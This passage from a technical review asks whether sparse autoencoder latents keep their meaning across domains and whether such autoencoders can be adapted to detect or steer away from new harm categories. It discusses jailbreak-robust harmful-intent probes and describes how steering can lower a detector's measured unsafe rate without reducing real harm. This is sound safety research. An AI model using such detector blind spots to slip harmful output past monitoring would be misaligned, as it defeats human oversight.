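The researchers used 2,000 SQuAD examples to find the best latents, then tested those latents on the other datasets without refitting. On SQuAD, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and the dense probe about 90%. Performance on the other datasets was much less predictable. At the later of the two layers tested, several latents and the dense probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the dense probe on IDK, and some did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ.

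Despite these failures, the SAE did have suitable latents. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent for each one with more than 80% accuracy. At the earlier layer, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those found by searching SQuAD. Combining up to five of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single latent.

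The datasets may not share one concept. A question about an unknown person and a sum with an undefined variable are unanswerable for different reasons, and a model could represent those reasons separately. The dense probe's results fit this explanation, since its accuracy on the other datasets varied widely depending on which SQuAD examples it was trained on.

The main results also use pre-activations. Many latents were inactive at the token tested, so fewer useful ones remained after thresholding, although some still transferred. Resetting the thresholds for the new domain might recover some of the others.

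### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more discouraging result in 2025. They trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, including when a jailbreak disguised the request. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They added four jailbreaks to the harmful requests. They also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

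The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. A dense probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected them to do better there, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

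Google DeepMind had trained the original SAEs on the chat model's activations for general text, formatted as user messages. To see whether this explained the poor results, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data that included the model's own responses. They also fine-tuned the existing SAEs, sometimes after resetting some of the latents to random values or adding the probe's prompts to the training mixture. All these methods helped about equally, closing roughly half the gap to the dense probe. This agrees with the refusal study's finding that the training text matters, but it doesn't show that training from scratch works better than fine-tuning. The researchers warn that their setup may have been too noisy to detect differences between the methods, and they did not try training only the encoder or only the decoder.

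They also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These are the losses in AUROC compared with a probe on the original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seemed to keep almost everything the probe needed on familiar kinds of prompt, but the loss was 16 to 27 times as large on unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that many different cues separate the familiar prompts, so a probe can do well after losing some of them, while fewer cues still work under a new jailbreak. Testing a reconstruction only on familiar data can therefore miss a serious loss.

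Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case representing it would take many latents even in a perfect SAE. The SAE may instead have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some directions. Or it may represent the misleading cues as well as the useful ones, so that a sparse probe is no more likely to rely on the useful ones. Better training could fix badly learned or missing concepts, but it would not reduce the number of latents that a complicated concept requires.

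SAEs did help in one way that is not reflected in the scores. Early in the project, the researchers found that one of the latents that best separated the two training datasets responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training any probe, so the dense probe's near-perfect score depended partly on the SAE. The researchers note, though, that simpler methods might have revealed the same problem.

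### Toxic text across languages

Two groups tested transfer on the same multilingual collection of toxic and ordinary text. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, and previously published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They summed each latent's activations over a text and recorded whether the total was above 1. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on these binary values for every latent in the SAE.

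Classifiers trained and tested in the same language did best, with an F1 score of up to 0.99 for English. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged. Classifiers trained on English did moderately worse in other languages. Tests on translated text also showed a moderate drop, so some of the loss may come from translation errors or differences in what each language's annotators considered toxic.

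Because the classifier uses all the latents, this is good evidence that the SAE's codes keep information about toxicity in several languages. It doesn't show that any one latent means the same thing in English and Russian, since the classifier could depend on hundreds of latents in combination. The same applies to a preliminary experiment in which Gallifant and colleagues classified images with an SAE trained on text. They also report that SAE features often beat dense probes, but the SAE features covered the whole text while the dense probes used only the last token, which could explain some of the advantage.

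*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a more direct test of individual latents. It covers 13 languages and two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each latent $f$, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active in toxic texts than in clean ones:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

The classification rule used the one to ten latents with the largest differences and flagged a text if any of them was active on any token. It had no trained weights. Each language had 4,000 examples for choosing latents and 1,000 for testing, half of them toxic.

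In English, F1 was above 0.90 for both models, compared with the 0.67 that flagging every text would score on this evenly split data. The English latents also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They did worse in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. Lists of latents chosen separately for each language overlapped most between related languages and in the middle layers. Transfer was better in the larger model.

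This is some of the clearest evidence that a few latents can keep their meaning across languages. However, the transfer scores are somewhat inflated because the best layer for each language was chosen using the test data. *Qwen-Scope* also reports no comparable dense probe, which makes the weak result in Amharic hard to explain. If a dense probe trained on English also failed in Amharic, the model would probably represent toxicity differently in that language or understand too little of it. If the dense probe succeeded, the problem would be in the SAE or the chosen latents.

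### Why the results differ

The studies ask different amounts of the SAE and measure success against different standards:

| Study | What the classifier reads | Compared with | Result in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heindrich and colleagues | Mainly one latent | Dense probe | From poor to better than the dense probe |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 latents | Dense probe | Worse |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All latents | Classifier trained in the target language | Moderately worse |
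| *Qwen-Scope* | 1 to 10 latents | Other languages | Good in related languages, worse in distant ones |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the concepts. Insults and slurs are often recognisable from a few words, so a single latent that responds to them can identify toxic text. Harmful intent depends on what the user wants done with the text, and a request to count the words in a threat contains the same threatening words as a real threat. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that SAE probes did better on simple datasets for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent.

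The comparison between sparse and dense probes also depends on how good the dense probe is. It was almost perfect on harmful intent, so a sparse probe could at best match it, but it did badly on celebrities, so a single latent could beat it.

None of the four studies measures the SAE's explained variance in the new domain alongside the probe's accuracy, so none shows directly how well one predicts the other. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) explains why the connection can be weak. Suppose one reconstruction halves the first entry of every activation and another halves the second. If the two entries are equally large on average, the two reconstructions have equal error, but the first mainly hurts classifiers that depend on the first entry.

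To measure this kind of loss, Deshpande compares the best linear predictions from the activations with the best ones from the reconstructions. Let $X$ hold one activation in each of its $n$ rows, and let $y$ list the values to predict. With a penalty $\rho$ on large weights, the best predictions are

$$K_X\,y, \qquad K_X = X(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1}X^\top$$

and the distortion for that task is $\|K_X y - K_{\hat X} y\|^2$. The paper proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same sparsity while each is better than the other on some task.

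Adding a sampled version of this distortion to the training loss reduced the distortion by 10.6–11.4% in three GPT-2 SAEs, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Tasks improved on average, but some became harder to predict. In a test on Pythia, probes limited to a few latents did not improve. Keeping information in the reconstruction is therefore a separate problem from giving each concept its own latent.

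### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also measured how useful the latents were in their SAEs with random parts. These are averages over three training runs of Batch TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

| What training could change | Explained variance | Concept detection, one latent | Concept detection, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
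| Everything, with decoder vectors kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Everything except random decoder vectors | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Everything except random encoder weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether editing latents changes one fact without disturbing others. In one experiment, researchers replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. They trained a mask to select which latents to replace, so a high score may depend on a combination of latents, none of which represents the country alone.

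The SAE with decoder vectors near random directions scored as well as the fully trained one on causal editing. Its latents were almost as interpretable, with an automatic interpretability score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures cannot show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

However, training can change a "near random" decoder vector more than the term suggests. Each vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. For a unit vector, the component perpendicular to that direction can therefore have a length of up to 0.6, or 36% of the squared length, and training can point that component at a concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 vectors could reach a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary concept direction is less than one in $10^{315}$.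 But a vector with a similarity of 0.6 to the concept could still be useful.

The interpretability and detection scores are also poor tests of the decoder, because both depend only on when latents are active. The encoder was free to learn in both versions with a restricted decoder, so their good scores are not surprising. The version with random encoder weights is the right comparison for the codes, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

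Full training was significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of using them. They also respond to the argument that groups of latents represent concepts even if single latents do not. They reply that people label and change latents one at a time, and that the best restricted versions came within 3–8% of full training even with five latents.

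Artificial data give more direct evidence, because the true concepts are known. In one test, activations with 100 entries were built from 3,200 concepts, which ranged from common to very rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. The SAEs therefore reconstructed the activations well while missing most rare concepts, much as the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE missed many London boroughs. TopK did not keep its advantage on real activations, so the exact percentages probably depend on the artificial setup.

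### What the random parts imply for transfer

Because a random half can also achieve a fairly good score, a fair test of whether a frozen half transferred compares it with both a random half and full retraining:

$$T = \frac{s_{\text{frozen}} - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $s$ is a score on the target domain, measured after the same amount of training and at the same L0. $T$ is 0 if the source-domain half is no better than a random one and 1 if keeping it works as well as retraining everything. Suppose explained variance is 0.58 with a random decoder, 0.75 with the frozen source decoder and 0.85 after full training. The frozen decoder reaches 88% of the full score, but $T$ is only 0.63.

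Even a high $T$ doesn't prove that concepts transferred. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a decoder that matches this pattern can reconstruct them better without representing any concept. When Korznikov and colleagues drew random decoder vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, explained variance rose from 0.430 to 0.570, a third of the gap between a uniformly random decoder and a fully trained one. A frozen source decoder has the same advantage if the source and target activations have similar covariance.

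A random comparison could also change how to read the refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues. They combined 64 of a base SAE's 65,536 decoder vectors and reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so a random direction's similarity to any fixed target is typically around $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. Among 65,536 random directions, the 64 closest to the target would have an average similarity $c$ of about 0.07. Adding $k$ such directions together gives a similarity of

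$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,c}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,c^2}}$$

With $k = 64$, this is about 0.49, almost the same as the real dictionary's 0.51. With only eight directions, the real dictionary does better, at 0.30 compared with about 0.22.

This comparison favours the random dictionary, because Galichin and colleagues ranked latents by their activations, not by how close their vectors were to the target. But the two rankings should overlap, since the refusal direction is a difference between average activations. The similarity of 0.51 is therefore weak evidence that the base dictionary contained the concept of refusal. The sum of random directions might also change the model's refusals. Someone would have to test this before treating the behavioural result as evidence of a reused concept.

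The evidence for the encoder view has the same gap. SafeDIG reports lower unsafe rates but no comparison with a random encoder and trained decoder, so the rates do not establish that its encoder detected the same concepts in the new category.

### Differences between training runs

If an SAE finds concepts that the model really uses, retraining it from a different random start should find many of the same ones. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m. They trained three SAEs at each sparsity level on the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as stable if both other SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

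| Active latents per token | Stable latents after 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% |
| 128 | 55.7% |
| 256 | 3.4% |

At 256, only about a fifth of the latents were active often enough to study, and just 16% of the latents still in use were stable. The researchers cite an earlier finding that allowing more active latents improves explained variance but makes more latents unstable, so better reconstruction can come with a less reproducible dictionary. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents between runs. Using the same data order probably made the Pythia latents easier to match.

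These results also support the defenders of SAEs. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its vectors, none of its latents reached a similarity of 0.7 with any latent in the other SAE. Matched latents from the real SAEs were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two sparser settings. The correlation for the second-best match was at most 0.03. Random directions could not produce this agreement. Vectors kept near random starting directions would usually fall short of 0.7 too. If two of them learned the same component of length 0.6 from unrelated starts, their similarity would be about 0.6², or 0.36.

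*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also found that stable latents need more data than good reconstruction does. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder vectors were still close to their random starts. It was 0.86 at the end. In the Pythia SAEs with 64 active latents, 15% of the classifiable latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

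A comparison between a source-domain SAE and one trained from scratch on the target needs to allow for variation between training runs. If two source SAEs with different random initializations share 64% of their latents, and the target SAE shares 60% with each of them, very little of the difference is due to the domain. Latents that recur across runs are not necessarily concepts that the model uses, because the same training data could lead every run to the same convenient but artificial division.

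Latents can also seem to disappear when they are only slightly too weak to be active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied attribution graphs, which estimate how changing a latent at one layer affects latents at a later layer. A graph moved from one training run to another lost much of its content, and the missing part was on latents just below the TopK cutoff. Comparing pre-activations as well as active latents would reveal such cases.

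### Tests for a reused concept

A convincing test of a frozen encoder or decoder compares it with a random one of the same size. A random decoder should use vectors with the covariance of the activations, and a random encoder should use random weights. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using the same data and settings, repeating the training with several seeds and comparing each measure separately. In a new domain, every version should train its other half on the same target data. The comparison shows whether training on the source contributed anything useful, but that contribution could be a set of directions rather than individual concepts.

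One way to test whether a concept has carried over is to choose a latent and its threshold using source data, then measure its accuracy on target examples without changing either. The examples should include difficult negatives, like the harmless tasks containing harmful text that Smith and colleagues used. Otherwise a latent for threatening words could be mistaken for a latent for harmful intent. If the latent fails, comparing it with the best latent chosen on target data and with a dense probe trained on source data would help explain why.

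| Source latent on target data | Best latent chosen on target data | Dense probe from the source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any result | Any result | The latent still detects the concept |
| Poor | Good | Any result | Another latent detects the concept in the new domain |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The model has a shared direction, but no single latent follows it |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model represents the concept differently, or the labels mean something else |

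The search for the best target latent needs separate examples for choosing and testing, because a small target dataset can seem to contain a good latent when none exists. With 100 examples split evenly between two classes, a latent unrelated to the label will classify about 50 correctly, with a standard deviation of 5. Among 131,000 such latents, the best would classify about 72 correctly if their errors were independent.

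A latent that passes the other tests could still fail to control the model's behaviour in the new domain, especially if the decoder has been retrained. The remaining test is to change the latent on target examples and measure both the behaviour it should control and some behaviour it should not affect. Changing the model's activations by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. The refusal study came close to this test by removing a single latent's direction, but that latent came from an SAE trained on chat text and had not been transferred from another domain.

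The measurement has to include the model's output, because accurate predictions about latents do not guarantee accurate predictions about behaviour. Li predicted how zeroing one latent in a Pythia-70M SAE would change the latents at the next layer. Allowing latents to enter or leave the top $k$ reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121. But when the predicted codes replaced the real ones in the model, the more accurate codes gave worse predictions of how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would change.

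## Covering a new category of harmful content

Suppose a company uses an SAE to keep a model from producing violent and sexual content, and now needs the same protection against advice on money laundering. The SAE may have latents for money laundering that the company has never used. It may have latents only for parts of the idea, such as moving money and hiding where it came from, or it may have no relevant latents. The best adaptation depends on which of these is true, and on whether the company wants to detect harmful content or steer the model away from it.

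### Detecting and steering

A detector reads only the code, so decoder-only fine-tuning cannot improve it, while steering depends on both the encoder and the decoder.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, steer Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by changing the strengths of selected latents. They add the SAE's reconstruction error back afterwards, so the new activation is

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F} (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

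where $F$ is the set of selected latents and $z'_i$ are their new strengths. If the unit vector $c$ is the direction of the harmful concept, the activation changes along it by $\sum_{i \in F} (z'_i - z_i)(d_i \cdot c)$. This is zero if none of the selected decoder vectors has a component along $c$, and the harmful content then passes through untouched. A tool that discarded the reconstruction error would remove a concept missing from the dictionary, but it would also remove everything else the SAE fails to represent.

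### A category that already has latents

Ordinary text contains a lot about crime and violence, so a general SAE often has latents for harms that a safety tool doesn't yet cover. LlamaScope, a published SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, has latents labelled as references to biological weapons, self-harm and cybersecurity threats. When the SAE already has the right latents, a company can keep the SAE unchanged and add those latents to its detector or steering list.

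To find safety latents, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* compares how often each latent is active in safety prompts and in general instructions:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{safety}}}{1-p_{\text{safety}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{general}}}{1-p_{\text{general}}}$$

The paper also adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A latent active in 10% of safety prompts and 2% of general ones scores 1.69. Any latent that scores above zero counts as safety-related, a generous rule that selects 54,390 latents, or 41% of the SAE, on one safety dataset. The researchers judged 40 of the 50 highest-scoring latents to be about safety, including one for women's health and reproductive rights. The other ten included one for pedicures. This breadth does little harm here because the aim was to choose varied training prompts, but a filter that blocked everything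 these latents respond to would block many harmless requests.

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, use a stricter comparison. They pair each harmful query with a rewritten version that leaves out the harmful concept and keeps everything else as similar as possible. For $n$ pairs, a latent's precision and recall are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum Q_C}{\sum Q_C + \sum Q_D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum Q_C}{n}$$

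where $Q_C$ is 1 if the latent is active on the harmful query and $Q_D$ is 1 if it is active on the rewritten one. With 200 pairs, a latent active on 90 harmful queries and 10 rewritten ones has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45. A latent for banking would be active on both versions of a money-laundering query, so its precision would be close to 0.5 and the filter would drop it.

Steering can work very well once the right latents are known. Cywiński and Deja tested their method on a benchmark of 50 artistic styles and 20 objects, using an SAE trained on images of all of them. To remove a style, they gave a single latent a negative strength at each step of image generation. A classifier failed to recognise the unwanted style in 95.8% of images and still recognised other styles in 99.1%. Removing 49 of the 50 styles at once worked about as well. An SAE with a latent for each category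 can therefore cover many categories without further training, at least when they are as distinct as artistic styles.

### A category that combines old latents

If the new category is a combination of concepts the SAE already represents, a detector needs only a new rule or classifier. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tested such rules in *LLMSymGuard*. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on 1,500 harmful prompts run through a small Llama model, and kept the 134 latents that responded to meaningful words. Each was strongly active on several categories of harm, so no single latent could identify a category.

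In its general form, their filter blocks a prompt when every latent in at least one listed set is active. The rules they tested were simpler and only counted active latents. The test used 250 harmful prompts from a dataset that the SAE had not trained on, and 250 harmless ones:

| Rule or classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any latent active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
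| At least eight latents active on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least ten activations in the whole prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier | 39.2% | 0.0% |

The eight-latent rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard but blocked more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot tuned each rule to maximize the gap between the rates at which it blocked harmful and harmless prompts. They apparently did this on the same test prompts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

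Steering away from a combination is harder because the decoder adds each latent's contribution separately. Suppose a recipe for a homemade explosive activates one latent for chemistry and another for household products. Suppressing both would also spoil a harmless answer about cleaning an oven. Intervening only when both latents are active would protect questions that involve just one, but the oven question involves both. Protecting it would require a detector that can tell the two requests apart. A new latent would help if the model has a separate direction for the dangerous combination.

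Some researchers doubt that ordinary SAEs can realistically capture each harm in a single latent. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that SAeUron's training can spread a concept over several latents, and proposes supervised training to tie concepts more closely to latents. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues argue that refusal and harmful compliance seem to depend on structure spread across the activation space. If so, adding one latent for a new category may not be enough to control that category.

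### A category with no latent

Cywiński and Deja ran a test close to this case. They trained another SAE on a random half of the 50 styles and tried to remove styles from both halves. The image generator had been fine-tuned on all 50, so only the SAE had not been trained on the other half.

| Styles | Unwanted style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the SAE's training | 99.76% | 99.23% | 98.48% |
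| Left out of the SAE's training | 51.00% | 67.38% | 98.36% |

Cywiński and Deja conclude that SAEs generalise effectively, since the method removed a style absent from the SAE's training data from just over half of the images. This would be a poor result for a safety tool, because nearly half of the images still had the unwanted style and the classifier no longer recognised about a third of the images in other styles. One explanation is that the best available latent for an unseen style is also used for other styles, so suppressing it damages them. The paper's score for keeping objects across all 50 styles is 80.74%, which is hard to reconcile with its scores above 98% for each half of the styles.

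This experiment used examples of the unseen styles to choose latents but didn't retrain the SAE, so it provides a baseline for adaptation but doesn't test any adaptation method. Decoder-only fine-tuning, as in SafeDIG, could at most change the decoder direction of an existing latent. A category that lacks both a detector and a decoder vector therefore needs new latents or full retraining.

To remove nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on activations from 30,000 ordinary image captions and added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that it could learn relevant latents. On the i2p benchmark, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 743 to 18. Cywiński and Deja don't report results without the two extra prompts, so it is unclear how much those contributed. When Xue and colleagues adapted the method to FLUX.1 Dev and used a broader measure of harm, the share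 of unsafe images for sexual prompts fell only from 16.49% to 14.93%.

An SAE with no latent for the new category might still show that an input is unusual. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that unfamiliar inputs, including jailbreaks, activate more concepts than normal text does, many of them spurious. A tool could send such prompts for review without identifying the kind of harm involved. It would also flag some harmless prompts, since typos have the same effect. A plain TopK SAE could not give this warning because its L0 is fixed. A company that only needs detection could train a dense probe on the model's activations instead of using an SAE.

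### An SAE adapted to safety text

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* describes the largest published attempt to add harm categories to an existing SAE. The researchers continued training LlamaScope's SAE for layer 24 on 327 million tokens of safety text from 51 public sources, mixed in equal parts with general text. Explained variance on unseen safety text rose from 0.730 to 0.843. On general text it rose from 0.756 to 0.760, so there was no forgetting by this measure. L0 was 46 on safety text and 54 on general text, compared with 50 for the original SAE.

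The paper doesn't mention freezing any weights. The decoder changed, since its vectors ended with an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to the originals. The encoder very probably changed too, because the set of safety latents is different and their scores depend only on when they are active. However, the researchers also gave all the latents a single new threshold after training, which could explain some of the difference.

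On the dataset where the original SAE had 54,390 safety latents, the adapted one has 58,729. Of these, 11,776 have an index (position in the list of latents) that was not in the original set, but about 7,400 of the original safety latents dropped out, so the net increase was 4,339. A latent could also enter the set just because its score moved from slightly below zero to slightly above it, so 11,776 is not the number of concepts the SAE gained.

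To label the adapted latents, the researchers gave a language model the text that activated each one most strongly and asked for a description. They report that most of these latents respond to harmful topics, such as layering (a stage of money laundering), stalking and harassment, illegal online marketplaces, and paying earlier investors with money from new ones. Others respond to common jailbreaks, such as instructions to adopt a persona or bypass content policies. The paper gives no score for how well the descriptions predict activation, which matters because the quality of labels depends heavily on the model that writes them. When Weng and colleagues compared three language models at this task, the share of labels that passed their accuracy threshold ranged from 43% to 80%.

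Some of the new latents may refine concepts that LlamaScope already had. One new latent responds to the word "self-harm", but the original SAE already had a latent for self-harm and suicide. It also had one for financial misconduct and fraud, which may have covered money laundering. Comparing each new decoder vector with all the old ones would show how many of the new latents are really new. Testing the best old latents on matched pairs about money laundering would show whether the original SAE needed adapting.

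### Whether the adapted SAE made models safer

The researchers used the adapted SAE to choose training data and did not test it for detection or steering. They picked 1,200 harmful prompts that together activated as many different safety latents as possible for their length. They picked another 1,200 prompts in the same way and rewrote them to be harmless but still sound harmful. They then fine-tuned two language models on these 2,400 examples and compared them with models fine-tuned on data chosen with the original SAE.

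| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, original → adapted SAE | Qwen3.5 9B, original → adapted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, S-Eval jailbreaks | 12.54% → 10.66% | 26.20% → 18.49% |
| Unsafe rate, SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | 3.24% → 3.28% | 8.00% → 2.70% |
| Unsafe rate, Jailbreak-Distillation | 0.00% → 1.29% | 2.58% → 5.16% |
| Average unsafe rate, six tests | 4.38% → 4.24% | 9.73% → 7.73% |
| Average refusal of harmless prompts, five tests | 27.73% → 32.20% | 15.87% → 15.95% |

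The Qwen model became somewhat safer without refusing many more harmless prompts, but the Llama model became hardly any safer and refused noticeably more of them. The paper concludes that a general SAE is good enough for choosing data and that the adapted SAE mainly helps with jailbreaks.

Even that benefit is uncertain, because the safety text used to train the SAE included the prompts from the evaluation benchmarks. The researchers point out that the fine-tuned models were never trained on this text. But an SAE trained on the test prompts may develop latents for them, which would bias data selection toward similar prompts.

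### Better reconstruction with fewer safety latents

Explained variance is a poor guide to how finely an SAE separates kinds of harm. To study this, Weng and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on text about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their final collection has 1,758 labelled safety latents, including 309 for pornography and its subcategories. They also varied how many of an SAE's 20,480 latents could be active at once. These are the results for the same part of layer 17:

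| Active latents | Squared reconstruction error | Safety latents found | Average label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.367 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.294 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.308 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.378 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | – |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no identifiable safety latents. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts occupy a small part of the activation space and that less sparse SAEs devote fewer latents to it. Anyone adapting an SAE to a new harm should therefore count the latents that distinguish it as well as measure reconstruction. The setting with the most safety latents also had the least accurate labels, so the count may overstate how useful those latents are. Label accuracy here is the correlation between a latent's real activations and those that a language model predicts from its label.

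The study doesn't test a category missing from the training text or compare these SAEs with one trained on general text. It shows that training on known harms can produce detailed latents for them, but it doesn't show that an old SAE would have lacked those latents.

### Blind detectors and blocked harmless requests

An automatic detector can make a tool look safer than it is. If a share $u$ of outputs is really harmful, and the detector flags a share $s$ of harmful outputs and $f$ of harmless ones, the measured unsafe rate is

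$$m = s\,u + f\,(1-u)$$

Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, and the detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. The measured rate of harmful outputs is then 8.9%. If steering leaves the harmful outputs just as harmful but changes their wording or appearance so that the detector flags only 40% of them, the measured rate falls to 4.9%.

The risk is greatest for a new category, because the detector may not cover it either. NudeNet, for example, cannot flag an image that promotes fraud. Llama Guard missed 60.8% of the harmful prompts in Aswal and Hudelot's test. As a safeguard, people can check a random sample of the outputs that the detector did not flag. If they find no harm in 300 of them, they can be 95% confident that the true rate among unflagged outputs is below 1%.

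Detectors can also register failures that did not happen. Cywiński and Deja used a classifier that always outputs one of the benchmark's objects, even when the SAE has removed the object and nothing has replaced it. Its output is then close to a guess, and if it happens to match the removed object, the test counts the adversarial prompt as successful. A separate measure of how well the images matched the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after these supposed successes. The opposite error is also possible, because a ruined image that the classifier cannot recognise counts as a successful removal.

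A model with a low unsafe rate can also refuse many harmless requests. In the data-selection study, a Llama model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts with safe responses had an average unsafe rate of 2.09%, compared with 4.38% for the model fine-tuned on the mixed dataset. But it refused 56% of harmless test prompts, twice as many as the other model.

Wrongly blocked requests matter even more when harmful ones are rare. In the test of the eight-latent rule from Aswal and Hudelot, 78.5% of the blocked prompts were harmful, but half of all the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% of real requests were harmful, 3.6% of the requests the same rule blocked would be harmful. The harmless test prompts should include some close to the new category, such as a bank employee's question about how to recognise money laundering.

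### Comparing the options

In this table, E marks entries based on experiments and D marks entries derived from how SAEs work. Most of the experiments were in other domains, such as chemistry or artistic styles, so their figures are only a rough guide to a new category of harm.

| Option | Weights trained | Data | Coverage of a category with no latent | Forgetting | Existing labels | Added L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
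| Keep the SAE and choose latents again | None | 20 prompts per style (E) | Weak: removed unseen styles in 51% of images (E) | None (D) | Still hold, but need checking on new text (D) | None (D) |
| Decoder-only fine-tuning | Decoder vectors and bias | 64 to about 2,000 samples (E) | No help with detection; steering only through old latents (D) | Mixed results with 20% replay (E) | Hold for what activates a latent (D); effects mostly keep their direction (E) | None (D) |
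| Encoder-only fine-tuning | Encoder rows, biases and thresholds | Not tested on a new category | Only if the dictionary has a suitable unused vector (D) | Possible (D) | May fail for what activates a latent (D) | None with TopK; otherwise varies (D) |
| Residual SAE | New latents only | At least 200 million tokens to avoid interference (E) | Both uses, if the old SAE fails to reconstruct the concept (D) | Almost none with enough data (E) | Still hold (D) | About 5 on the new domain and at most 1 on general text (E) |
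| Full fine-tuning | All | 654 million tokens, half of them safety text (E) | Both uses, if training creates a latent (D) | Severe without replay; none measured with half general text (E) | Need checking, as decoder vectors moved substantially (E) | −4 on safety text and +4 on general text (E) |
| Separate SAE trained from scratch | All, in a new SAE | 50 to 400 million tokens (E) | Both uses, if the training text includes the category (D) | None if the old SAE stays in use (D) | Hold for the old SAE; the new one needs its own (D) | The new SAE's full L0 if both run together (D) |
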